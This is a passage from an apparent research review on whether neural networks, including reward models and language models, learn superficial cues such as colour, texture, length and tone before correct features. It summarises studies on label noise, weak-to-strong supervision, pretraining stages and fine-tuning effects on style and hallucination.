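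Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that predicted the label. When the circle was four times as large as the square, ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the circle even when the square's colour was the better predictor. Length and tone may have a similar advantage in text, since they affect a whole response while a factual error may take up one word, but image results can only suggest this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists work beyond classification and beyond vision among the field's main gaps.

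### Following the loss during training

Of these studies, *Learning from Failure* has the best evidence of the order in which networks learn attributes, because it tracked the loss on agreeing and conflicting examples throughout training. Its main control swapped the roles of the two attributes. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. One network learned to name the digit and another the colour. The paper did the same with photographs, where the second attribute was a type of image corruption, such as noise or blur. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the two attributes are unrelated.

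| What the network had to name | Misleading attribute | Trained on biased data | Trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Colours nearly halved the accuracy of a network learning digits, but digits did no harm to a network learning colours. The delayed fall in the loss on conflicting examples also appeared only when the network was learning digits. The correlation between the two attributes is equally strong in both directions, so predictivity can't explain the difference.

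How well a network recovers depends on the number of conflicting examples. When 5% of the training images conflicted, the finished digit network classified 75.2% of conflicting test images correctly. This fell to 44.8% with 1% and 28.2% with 0.5%. A network that used only colour would get none of them right, so even the network trained with 0.5% had learned something about digits. Shah and colleagues found a more extreme result, complete neglect of complex features, though conflicts were as common in their 95% dataset as in the 5% case here.

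*Learning from Failure* also used the order of learning to correct the bias. It trained two networks side by side. The first used a modified loss that multiplied each example's gradient by a power of the probability the network already gave to the right label. This reduced the influence of examples the network still got wrong, which kept it biased. The second network was trained with extra weight on the examples the first did badly on. With 1% conflicting images, this raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 50.3% to 74.0%.

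The method works only if the first network learns the harmful cue early. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports a similar limitation in its measure of availability, which cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another one.

### Making the cue unreliable early in training

If networks settle on a shortcut early, making it unreliable at the start of training might keep them from using it later. Park, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They assigned a texture to each class and laid a texture over every photograph. In the first stage of training, they controlled how often the texture matched the photograph's class. With ten classes, a 10% match makes the texture uninformative. They then trained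 the same networks on data in which texture was a strong shortcut.

The next table gives results on conflicting images, averaged over two types of network and three runs of each. "Object" means the network predicted the object's class, and "texture" means it predicted the texture's class.

| Texture match in first stage | Object, before shortcut training | Texture, before | Object, after one epoch of it | Texture, after one epoch |
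|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Making texture an unreliable cue reduced the networks' reliance on it only while that training lasted. After one epoch of shortcut-rich training, the best group went from 6.8% to 82.7% texture answers, and after 48 epochs every group answered by texture 100% of the time. Degrading the images in the first stage while keeping a perfectly matching texture did not prevent this reliance, as the networks gave the texture's class 98.1% of the time even before the second stage.

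The best group's object accuracy was only 30.5% to begin with, so it had little room to fall. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, the early benefit lasted longer. After a first stage with a 25% match and then one epoch of biased training, a small convolutional network still classified 63.3% of conflicting digits correctly, and a small attention-based network 95.4%. Perhaps content that a network has learned well is harder to displace, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

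Park and colleagues also fitted simple classifiers to fixed image features, most of them from pretrained networks. Of their experiments, this is the closest to a reward model that trains only a final layer on top of a language model. When texture matched the object 75% of the time, these classifiers named the object in 44.9% of conflicting images and the texture's class in 29.3%. The networks trained from the start on images named the object in 8.8% and the texture's class in 74.7%. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that good pretrained features can make a classifier much more likely to use content. The same features did not help much when the texture always matched the object, and the classifiers then named the object in only 11.4% of conflicting images.

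### Learning the rule before the exceptions

In experiments with wrong labels, networks seem to learn correct patterns before they memorise the errors. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels in two image datasets with random ones. Although the networks were large enough to memorise all the labels, their accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before their training accuracy became high. Validation accuracy then declined as the networks fitted the random labels.

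Arpit and colleagues also measured the complexity of the learned rule by the share of validation images for which a tiny change to the input could change the network's answer. This share rose sharply as the networks went from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise. In another test, they trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different starting weights. With real data, many images came out consistently right or consistently wrong across the networks. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images therefore share patterns, absent from random inputs, that make some of them easy to learn early.

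When most training labels are random, a network still learns the correct labels first because the correct label is by far the most common one for each class. Suppose there are ten classes and 80% of the labels are random. Among pictures of cats, 20% keep their label and another 8% get "cat" by chance, so 28% are labeled correctly. The other 72% are split evenly among the nine wrong labels, at 8% each. Training on these wrong labels pushes the network toward nine different answers, and no feature of the picture predicts which one applies.

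Liu and colleagues also argued in 2020 that correctly labelled examples dominate the overall gradient early in training, as *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes. The network therefore often predicts the true class even for training examples with wrong labels. Later it memorises the wrong labels and loses much of this accuracy.

In both kinds of experiment, the network first fits a pattern that many examples share and that it can extract easily, so neither shows a general preference for truth or for superficial cues. Random labelling errors share no pattern, so the true class is the easiest thing to learn. A planted colour or texture is a shared pattern that is even easier to learn than the true class. *Learning from Failure* draws the same connection with the work of Arpit and colleagues.

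### Random errors and systematic errors

Errors in human labels are rarely random. The two-weight reward model shows what changes when these errors follow a cue such as length. Suppose the two responses have equal length in 60% of pairs, the correct one is longer in 20%, and the incorrect one is longer in 20%. If raters choose the longer response whenever the lengths differ and the correct one otherwise, they are wrong in 20% of pairs, and length and correctness have signals of equal size.

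At the start, correctness's contribution to the margin grows at 0.3 per unit of time and length's at 0.2. At first the model ranks every pair correctly, including the 20% that the raters got wrong. But the mislabeled pairs keep increasing the length weight. A numerical solution of the equations shows length overtaking correctness just before time 7. From then on the model reproduces all of the raters' mistakes, and its true accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

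If the length signal is three times as large, length contributes more than correctness from the first step, and the model is never more accurate than its raters. If the raters instead make the same number of mistakes at random, the length weight stays at zero and the contribution of correctness settles at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The model then keeps ranking every pair correctly, because its two weights cannot reproduce random mistakes. A large network could still memorise the individual mistakes.

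This affects whether early stopping helps. Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out data, before the network has fit the errors. When errors are random, early stopping can find the best checkpoint even if the held-out labels also contain errors. If raters are wrong at random in 20% of pairs, a model with true accuracy q agrees with them on a fraction 0.2 + 0.6q of pairs. Agreement rises with true accuracy, so the same checkpoint is best by either measure. For example, a drop in true accuracy from 90% to 80% lowers agreement from 74% to 68%.

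Early stopping based on labels from the raters who follow length chooses the wrong checkpoint. When the model starts to favor length over correctness, its agreement with these raters rises from 80% to 100%, just as its true accuracy falls. To catch this, developers need held-out pairs that someone has checked independently. Choosing when to stop can be a problem even with good labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) notes that early stopping may help with noisy labels, but also cites work on epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. The first peak in accuracy may then not be the highest.

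Real annotators' errors fall between these two cases. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labelling errors on CIFAR-10 images with artificial errors at the same rate. Networks memorised the human errors more easily. The paper's explanation is that people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, so their mistakes are related to what is in the picture. Learning these mistakes was therefore closer to learning a rule than to memorising a list of exceptions.

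### A strong model with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied errors of this intermediate kind in language models. They wanted to know what happens when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. They first trained a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

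PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks drawn from 22 datasets. GPT-4 therefore did not simply copy the weaker model, although copying would have fitted the training labels better. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already represents the task well, and that the weak labels only need to bring this out. Adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions raised the share of the gap recovered to nearly 80%.

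Reward modelling went much worse. Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5-level model on a GPT-2-level model's labels for ChatGPT preference data. They describe generalization beyond the teacher as particularly poor in this task, and even their best methods left most students far from closing the gap. A high PGR would also mean less here than in other tasks, because the reference labels are preferences. A student that closes the gap has become better at predicting what raters choose, but may not recognise correct answers.

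The final scores don't show the order of learning. A student could beat its teacher early in training and copy the teacher's errors later, as the two-weight model does. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's mistakes are harder to handle than uniform noise because they depend on the example. Early stopping could preserve the student's advantage if the mistakes take longer to learn than the task. But choosing the checkpoint by agreement with the teacher would reward copying, and choosing it by accuracy would require correct labels, which nobody has in the situation the experiment is meant to imitate.

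Strong models may also copy human supervisors' errors more readily than these results suggest. A strong model may have no existing features that predict GPT-2's mistakes, so it has to learn them from the labels. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have well-developed representations of human behaviour, which would make human errors easier to imitate. If raters like confident answers, for instance, a model trained on a lot of human writing can probably already distinguish which answers sound confident.

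## Language-model pretraining: word statistics, grammar, facts

A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so what that model has learned affects what the reward model can use. Pretraining is also useful for studying the order in which models learn things, because several groups have saved checkpoints throughout training. Researchers compare the model's predictions with those of much simpler rules, such as always predicting common words, and look for the checkpoint where the two match most closely. They don't plant shortcuts in the training text.

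### Common words, then word pairs

A unigram model ignores context and gives each word a probability equal to its share of the training text. A bigram model uses only the preceding word, and an n-gram model uses the preceding n − 1 words. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four neural networks to predict words and compared them with unigram and bigram models throughout training. They had the networks predict randomly chosen tokens in 16,000 held-out sequences. They then measured how far a network's probabilities Q were from the simple model's probabilities P with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

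KL = Σ P(w) × log₂(P(w) / Q(w)),

which adds up over all words w and is zero when the two match exactly.

The networks' divergence from the unigram model fell early in training, then rose as they began to use context. Their divergence from the bigram model also fell, and kept falling for a while after they had started to move away from the unigram model. The early part of that fall is weak evidence that the networks were learning bigram statistics, because the two simple models overlap, but the later part can't come from word frequency alone.

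The networks moved towards word frequencies even where this made their predictions worse. A network that guesses evenly among all the tokens in the vocabulary gives each one a surprisal (−log₂ of its probability) of 14.9 bits. A word that makes up one token in a million has a surprisal of 19.9 bits under a unigram model, which predicts words from their frequency alone, so a network that learns the frequencies gets worse at predicting that word. Chang and Bergen saw this with "lollipop", whose surprisal rose towards its unigram value before it fell.

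Word frequency also explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the networks learned 611 common words, compared with about 1% in children. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) extended this kind of analysis to individual examples and assessed how features such as n-gram probability affect the speed and stability of learning.

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, compared patterns of mistakes instead of probabilities. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical challenges with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. At each checkpoint of a small GPT-2 model, they correlated its 67 accuracies with those of simpler models. The correlation with a unigram model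 was strong at first but quickly dropped. Early on, the small GPT-2 also resembled a model that uses the preceding words but ignores their order. Later it was closer to n-gram models, which use word order.

The unigram model can't use grammar. It favors the more common word, so it scored 100% on the seven challenges where that word is always right and 0% on the eight where it is always wrong. On three of those eight, the small GPT-2 also started at 0%, where guessing would give 50%, and then improved. This is close to the result sought in the decisive test, where a model scores below chance on held-out conflict pairs and then recovers. Here, word frequency is the surface cue and grammaticality is the feature to learn. But the small GPT-2 did well on four of the eight from the start, so even its earliest checkpoints used more than word frequency.

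The order was also stable. Models of two sizes, compared at equal levels of overall performance, had accuracy profiles that correlated above 0.9.

### Testing models on text with only simple statistics

A model can resemble a bigram model without relying only on bigram statistics. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change or remove the other statistics in the data. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers first use low-order statistics, such as the mean and covariance of the pixels, and only later higher-order ones. This held even for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

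In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real data and tested them on altered or synthetic data. They reasoned that a network using only low-order statistics should change its answer when those statistics change, and should do just as well when everything else is random. In one test, they edited photographs so that the pixel means and covariances matched those of a different class. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited photographs to the new class, compared with 10% by chance. With more training, the networks became less sensitive to these edits.

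They proved that n-gram frequencies in text play the same role as means and covariances. If each token is written as a list of zeros with a single 1, the average of these lists gives the token frequencies, and the average product of entries at two positions gives the frequencies of token pairs. Text sampled from a bigram model therefore has realistic frequencies of token pairs and is otherwise as random as possible.

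Belrose and colleagues measured the loss on random unigram and bigram text at checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For both kinds of text, the loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for unigram text, then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. A model that simply added new knowledge to its word statistics would not get worse at predicting this text. By step 1,000, the models were apparently predicting structure that the random text didn't have.

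The second fall in loss seems to have a different cause. In the largest model, it coincided with the appearance of in-context learning, where predictions improve through a sequence as the model picks up the sequence's pattern. Belrose and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The loss never rose on text sampled from 3-gram and 4-gram models, so the clear stages appear only for the simplest statistics.

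Their explanation for the learning order is heuristic. The expected loss can be written as a sum with one term for each statistic of the data, and the factor on each term shrinks rapidly as the order of the statistic rises. Low-order terms therefore account for more of the initial loss, and gradient descent can lower the loss fastest by fitting them.

These results support the claim about surface cues only by analogy, because they concern word frequency rather than tone or confidence. The analogy has some basis, since counting words such as "definitely" and "perhaps" can help separate confident from hedged prose but can't establish the answer to an arithmetic problem. However, pretraining teaches a model to predict both kinds of prose, not to rank one above the other. The model's early ability to distinguish them is a reason to expect a reward model to learn confidence quickly, but it doesn't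 show that reward models do.

### Grammar appears in stages

Some of what a model learns early also helps it get things right later. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words. BERT's attention heads control which other words affect its representation of each word. During a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, rose sharply just afterwards.

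To test whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. Models trained with this penalty throughout did not develop the more complex grammatical abilities. Encouraging this attention instead made the loss improve sooner but end up worse. Models penalized for only the first 3,000 steps did better than normal ones well after both had learned grammar, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

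Chen and colleagues interpret this as competition between a simple strategy and other useful ones, much like the simplicity bias in image classifiers. In the classifiers, however, the simple cue kept the network from using the feature that mattered. Here the simple structure was necessary for correct grammar, so a simple feature learned early is not always a shortcut.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, provide evidence against a steady progression from particular words to abstract categories. They studied groups of verbs that take the same preposition but different kinds of noun. For example, a recipient is likely after "gave it to the", while a place is likely after "walked to the". If GPT-2 learned verb by verb, "give" and "sell" would first develop separate patterns and only later form a group. If it learned the category first, the giving verbs would separate from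 the motion verbs before they differed from one another.

Jian and Manning averaged a small GPT-2 model's next-word probabilities for each verb over many sentences at 450 checkpoints, and measured the distance between every pair of verbs. The giving and motion verbs separated as groups 50 steps before verbs within either group began to differ. For two other groups, one including "speak" and "meet" and the other "spray" and "load", the groups began to separate at the same time as the verbs within them began to differ. In a comparison model that only counted which nouns occurred with each verb, the giving verbs instead drifted apart at first and then came together as the model counted more text.

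Jian and Manning found that the model learned different kinds of grammar in separate stages, in the same order in three training runs. It began to distinguish verbs that need an object from verbs that don't within 100 steps, groups of verbs such as giving and motion after 100 steps, and relative clauses after about 1,000. The result for verb groups challenges a strict sequence of n-gram stages, because the word just before the blank is always "the", so the model has to use a verb further back to tell giving from motion.

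These results are evidence against equating "surface" with "specific to individual words". They don't show that models learn correctness early, since a sentence can have a recipient in the right place and still be false. They also fit the idea that networks first learn what many examples share, because a group of about 35 verbs provides far more evidence for a common pattern than any one verb provides for its own. Jian and Manning acknowledge that frequency might explain the order of the stages, and they tested only one architecture, on English. The 50-step lead is also less certain than the stages, because a statistical test for a consistent difference between groups may detect smaller changes than an average distance does.

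### Facts take longer than grammar

The best direct comparison of grammar and facts here comes from *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021). They repeated the pretraining of RoBERTa, a masked language model with 125 million weights, and tested about 62 checkpoints over a million updates. For some tests, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations to predict labels such as parts of speech. For others, they used the model's own probabilities, for instance to choose between two sentences or fill in the blank in "You can use ___ to bathe your dog."

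They recorded how much of pretraining it took to reach 97% of the best score on each type of test. The last two rows of the table come from a separate experiment, in which they fine-tuned 14 of the checkpoints on labelled examples.

| What the test covers | How the model answers | Share of pretraining needed |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech and similar labels | Classifier on internal representations | 20% |
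| Grammar (BLiMP) | Compares sentences | 36% |
| Facts, with some common sense | Fills in a blank | Over half, on most tests |
| Common sense | Compares sentences | Over half, on most tests |
| Acceptability of sentences | Fine-tuned model | 16% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Fine-tuned model | 32% |

Some types of test are harder than others. To get a fact right, the model had to rank the correct word above every other word in its vocabulary, whereas guessing between two sentences is right half the time. Setting the threshold as a share of the best score also makes it easier to reach on two-choice tests, because guessing already scores 50%. If the best score is 80%, a checkpoint reaches the threshold at 77.6%, which is only 92% of the improvement over guessing. But the common-sense tests in the fourth row also compared sentences, as BLiMP does, and most of them still took longer than the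 grammar tests, so the format alone doesn't explain the delay.

Frequency probably explains part of why models learn grammar before facts. Almost any text contains evidence about subject–verb agreement, while a particular person's birthplace may appear in very few documents. Liu and colleagues also trained models on text from a single domain, and found that the choice of domain affected factual knowledge more than any other kind. A model trained only on stories learned facts very slowly, perhaps because stories contain few of them. For every domain and corpus size they tried, models learned facts later than grammar. In the earlier toy example, correctness similarly depended on a thousand separate facts, each relevant to very few pairs.

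RoBERTa barely learned most of the reasoning tasks. It did no better than guessing when it had to compare the sizes of objects. In another test, it had to complete sentences such as "A chicken ___ has horns" with a frequency word, from "never" to "always", and it performed best before any training. This test is relevant to confidence because the model must match the strength of a claim to the facts, which is harder than recognising a strong claim.

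These results don't show when larger models learn to reason. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) concluded that language models have basic reasoning abilities, though these are sensitive to the exact input. RoBERTa's failure is therefore not a general limit on language models, and it doesn't show which comes first in a model that learns both reasoning and factual recall.

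Of these tests, sentiment classification is the closest to tone. By 32% of the way through pretraining, the checkpoints had become good starting points for classifying film reviews, well before the model had finished learning most of the facts. However, fine-tuning also teaches the model about sentiment, so this result measures how useful each checkpoint is as a starting point. A favourable review also isn't the same as a confident answer. A more direct test would fine-tune each checkpoint on two tasks: telling hedged from assertive versions of the same statement, and telling true from false statements with the same wording. If the first task became easy much earlier, that would be evidence about confidence.

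### Having a feature and preferring it

A model may represent a feature long before it uses that feature instead of an easier one. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to test for these two stages separately. They pretrained three RoBERTa models on each of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

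They then fine-tuned every model to sort sentences into two classes. In one of their tasks, every positive training example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". Every negative example lacked both properties. The grammatical rule and the surface rule therefore fitted the training data equally well. The test sentences separated them:

- "A cat is chasing the mouse" is positive by the grammatical rule and negative by the surface rule.
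- "The cat chased a mouse" is negative by the grammatical rule and positive by the surface rule.

Searching for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence would not be enough, because some sentences had an "-ing" verb in a subordinate clause. The test sentences also came from different templates than the training sentences, so the models couldn't succeed by recognising a template.

In total, Warstadt and colleagues paired four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 such tasks. The surface features were sentence length, capitalisation as in a title, the presence of "the", whether it came first in the sentence, and whether it came before "a". Their linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers and the labels under the grammatical rule. When the two classes are equally common and the errors fall evenly between them, this works out as

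linguistic bias score = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A model that always follows grammar scores +1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1.

Before looking at these scores, Warstadt and colleagues checked whether each model could learn each feature without a competing cue. Most could, even after little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features: whether a sentence contains an adjective and whether it has a particular construction. The main results exclude any run in which the model had failed to learn either of the two features being compared.

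When a surface rule and a grammatical rule both fitted the data, every model pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often used the surface rule. The models therefore needed much more text to prefer grammatical features than to represent them.

In further runs, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule, which serve the same purpose as conflict pairs. The next table shows how many of these examples it took for models to begin to favor the grammatical rule over the surface rule.

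| Words of pretraining text | Conflicting examples needed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Shift already under way with none |

This experiment tests two of the three meanings of "before", the ones about data and reliance. It used separate models for each amount of text, so the results don't show a single network changing its preference during training. Warstadt and colleagues also chose model sizes to suit each corpus, and the public model had trained on a wider range of sources. Some of the change between 1 billion and 30 billion words may be due to those differences rather than to the amount of text.

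The strength of the surface bias also depended on the cue. Models strongly preferred to classify by capitalisation, but most chose grammar over sentence length, even without conflicting examples. This is some evidence that pretrained models are not inclined to use length whenever it fits the labels. If they aren't, the length bias of reward models would have to come mainly from their preference data or later training. But the tests used single, artificial sentences, and a difference of a few words may be much harder for a model to detect than the difference between a one-line answer and four paragraphs.

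Correctness is probably harder to learn than any of the grammatical features in this experiment. In a preliminary test, only the model trained on 30 billion words could learn to identify sentences that contain a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big", even with no competing cue. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data to represent features that combine grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and to prefer them. Later models have had far more data, up to 1.5 trillion tokens by 2023 according to Chang and Bergen.

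The table also suggests that a shortage of conflicting examples may not be the main problem for reward models. Length already fails to predict the label in more than 40% of the question-answering pairs that Singhal and colleagues examined. The models here needed conflicts in at most about 1% of examples if they had at least 10 million words of pretraining and already represented the better feature. If a base model can't yet distinguish right answers from wrong ones, adding conflict pairs will make length a less reliable predictor without giving the reward model a better one.

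## Fine-tuning: style and format against knowledge and correctness

Every example response in supervised fine-tuning has both style and content, so researchers can compare how much of each the model learns. Some kinds of reinforcement learning use separate rewards for format and correctness, so researchers can track both during training.

### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open language models on ChatGPT's responses, and many reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Their main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 responses from a published comparison of ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens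 of this data.

About 70 crowd workers compared the new models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 held-out prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations as equal to or better than ChatGPT's responses. But accuracy on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving stayed flat or fell, and more data of the same kind did not help. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the LLaMA model with 13 billion weights dropped from 20% to 15%, and the one with 7 billion from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%.

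The models' style changed much more. The next table compares their responses with ChatGPT's response to the same prompt. The last column compares a second ChatGPT response with the first, and their similarity is roughly the best an imitator could achieve.

| | LLaMA before training | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
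| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The model trained on 20 million tokens (roughly 300 steps at the paper's batch size) already sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, but it had closed only about half of the gap in the use of lists. Closing that gap took nearly all the data. Models therefore don't learn all surface cues at the same time. Tone came first here, but it also had less room to improve, since LLaMA sounded authoritative more than half the time before any fine-tuning.

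The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned a conversational style could score lower without having lost any knowledge. The same mismatch could have hidden a small gain in knowledge.

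Training the models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised accuracy to 22% for the smaller LLaMA and 27% for the larger one. This closed 36% and 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. Fine-tuning can therefore raise factual scores when the examples resemble the test. Some of the gain may come from format, because the models were trained to answer in a few words.

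Nearly every response in the broad dataset showed ChatGPT's tone and layout, but very few related to any given fact in the test. The dataset was also about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. We would therefore expect the model to need far fewer examples to learn the style than to learn the facts.

The gap between ratings and benchmarks matters for reward models because they are trained on ratings. In one example, both ChatGPT and the best imitation model explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both responses opened with an overview, listed the differences and ended with a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was completely wrong. When GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers as judge, its judgments showed the same trends.

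### Facts the model does not already know

LLaMA had presumably already learned some of the facts in ChatGPT's responses but not others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, separated these two kinds of fact. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not yet been fine-tuned. To get different answers, they varied the worked examples in the prompt and the randomness of the sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts.

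They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. On every dataset, it learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model gave the right answer for most of the known training facts but only a few of the unknown ones. With half the facts unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs, by which time the model had learned the whole training set.

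None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues therefore treat the fall in accuracy as a measure of hallucination. To find out whether the unknown facts were harmful or merely useless, they trained models with those facts removed. This made almost no difference to peak accuracy, but after 50 epochs these models were clearly more accurate.

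A simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy across datasets and epochs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer correctly, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If the model learns unknown facts amounting to another tenth of the training set, predicted accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. A similar equation held for question types absent from training. For example, learning unfamiliar locations could make the model worse at saying who founded something.

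The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% at the best checkpoint and 55.8% after 50 epochs.

In these results, a model quickly learns to give answers it learned in pretraining, and only new facts take a long time. This complicates the idea that models learn correctness late. It resembles the experiments by Arpit and colleagues, in which networks learned the real pattern before they memorised random labels. The new facts here are true, but nothing the model learned earlier would predict them, so it has to memorise them one by one.

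Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on questions with very short answers. It is also unsettled why learning new facts harms a model's answers about old ones. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), later work by Sun and colleagues points to a more specific effect, in which the words of newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

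### How a model learns to sound certain without knowing

One of the unknown questions was "Where is Benedict located?", and the answer was Hubbard County. As an invented example, suppose a model gives a 60% probability to a hedged reply such as "I'm not sure" and splits the remaining 40% equally among 50 counties. The right answer then has a probability of 0.4/50, or 0.8%, and the training loss, minus the logarithm of that probability, is 4.83.

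If the model stops hedging, the probability of the right answer rises to 1/50 and the loss falls to 3.91, even though the model has learned nothing about Benedict. The same change lowers the loss on every other training example that gives a direct answer, whether or not the model knows the fact, so the updates from these examples reinforce one another. To remove the remaining 3.91, the model has to learn this particular fact, which does almost nothing to lower the loss on the other examples.

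At this stage, the model guesses confidently. It has learned to name a county, which is the right kind of answer, and never to decline. Training on human approval can add to this confidence, but ordinary fine-tuning on only confident examples is enough to produce it.

In the experiment with half the facts unknown, PaLM 2 answered every test question at its best checkpoint and got 57% wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown training facts with "I don't know." The new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and was right on 61.8% of those. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

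With the new labels, always giving an answer no longer fits the data, because the right response depends on whether the model knows the fact. The model learned this distinction, at least roughly. So a confident style was easy to learn from the original data partly because it fit every example.

This explains why a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but not why it later gets worse on facts it does know. The model was already answering every question at its best checkpoint, so hedging less can't have caused the later fall in accuracy.

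### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a language model gains almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for this later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights, fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples whose prompts were varied and whose responses shared a uniform style. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged its responses at least as good as those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65%. The workers also tended to prefer it to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

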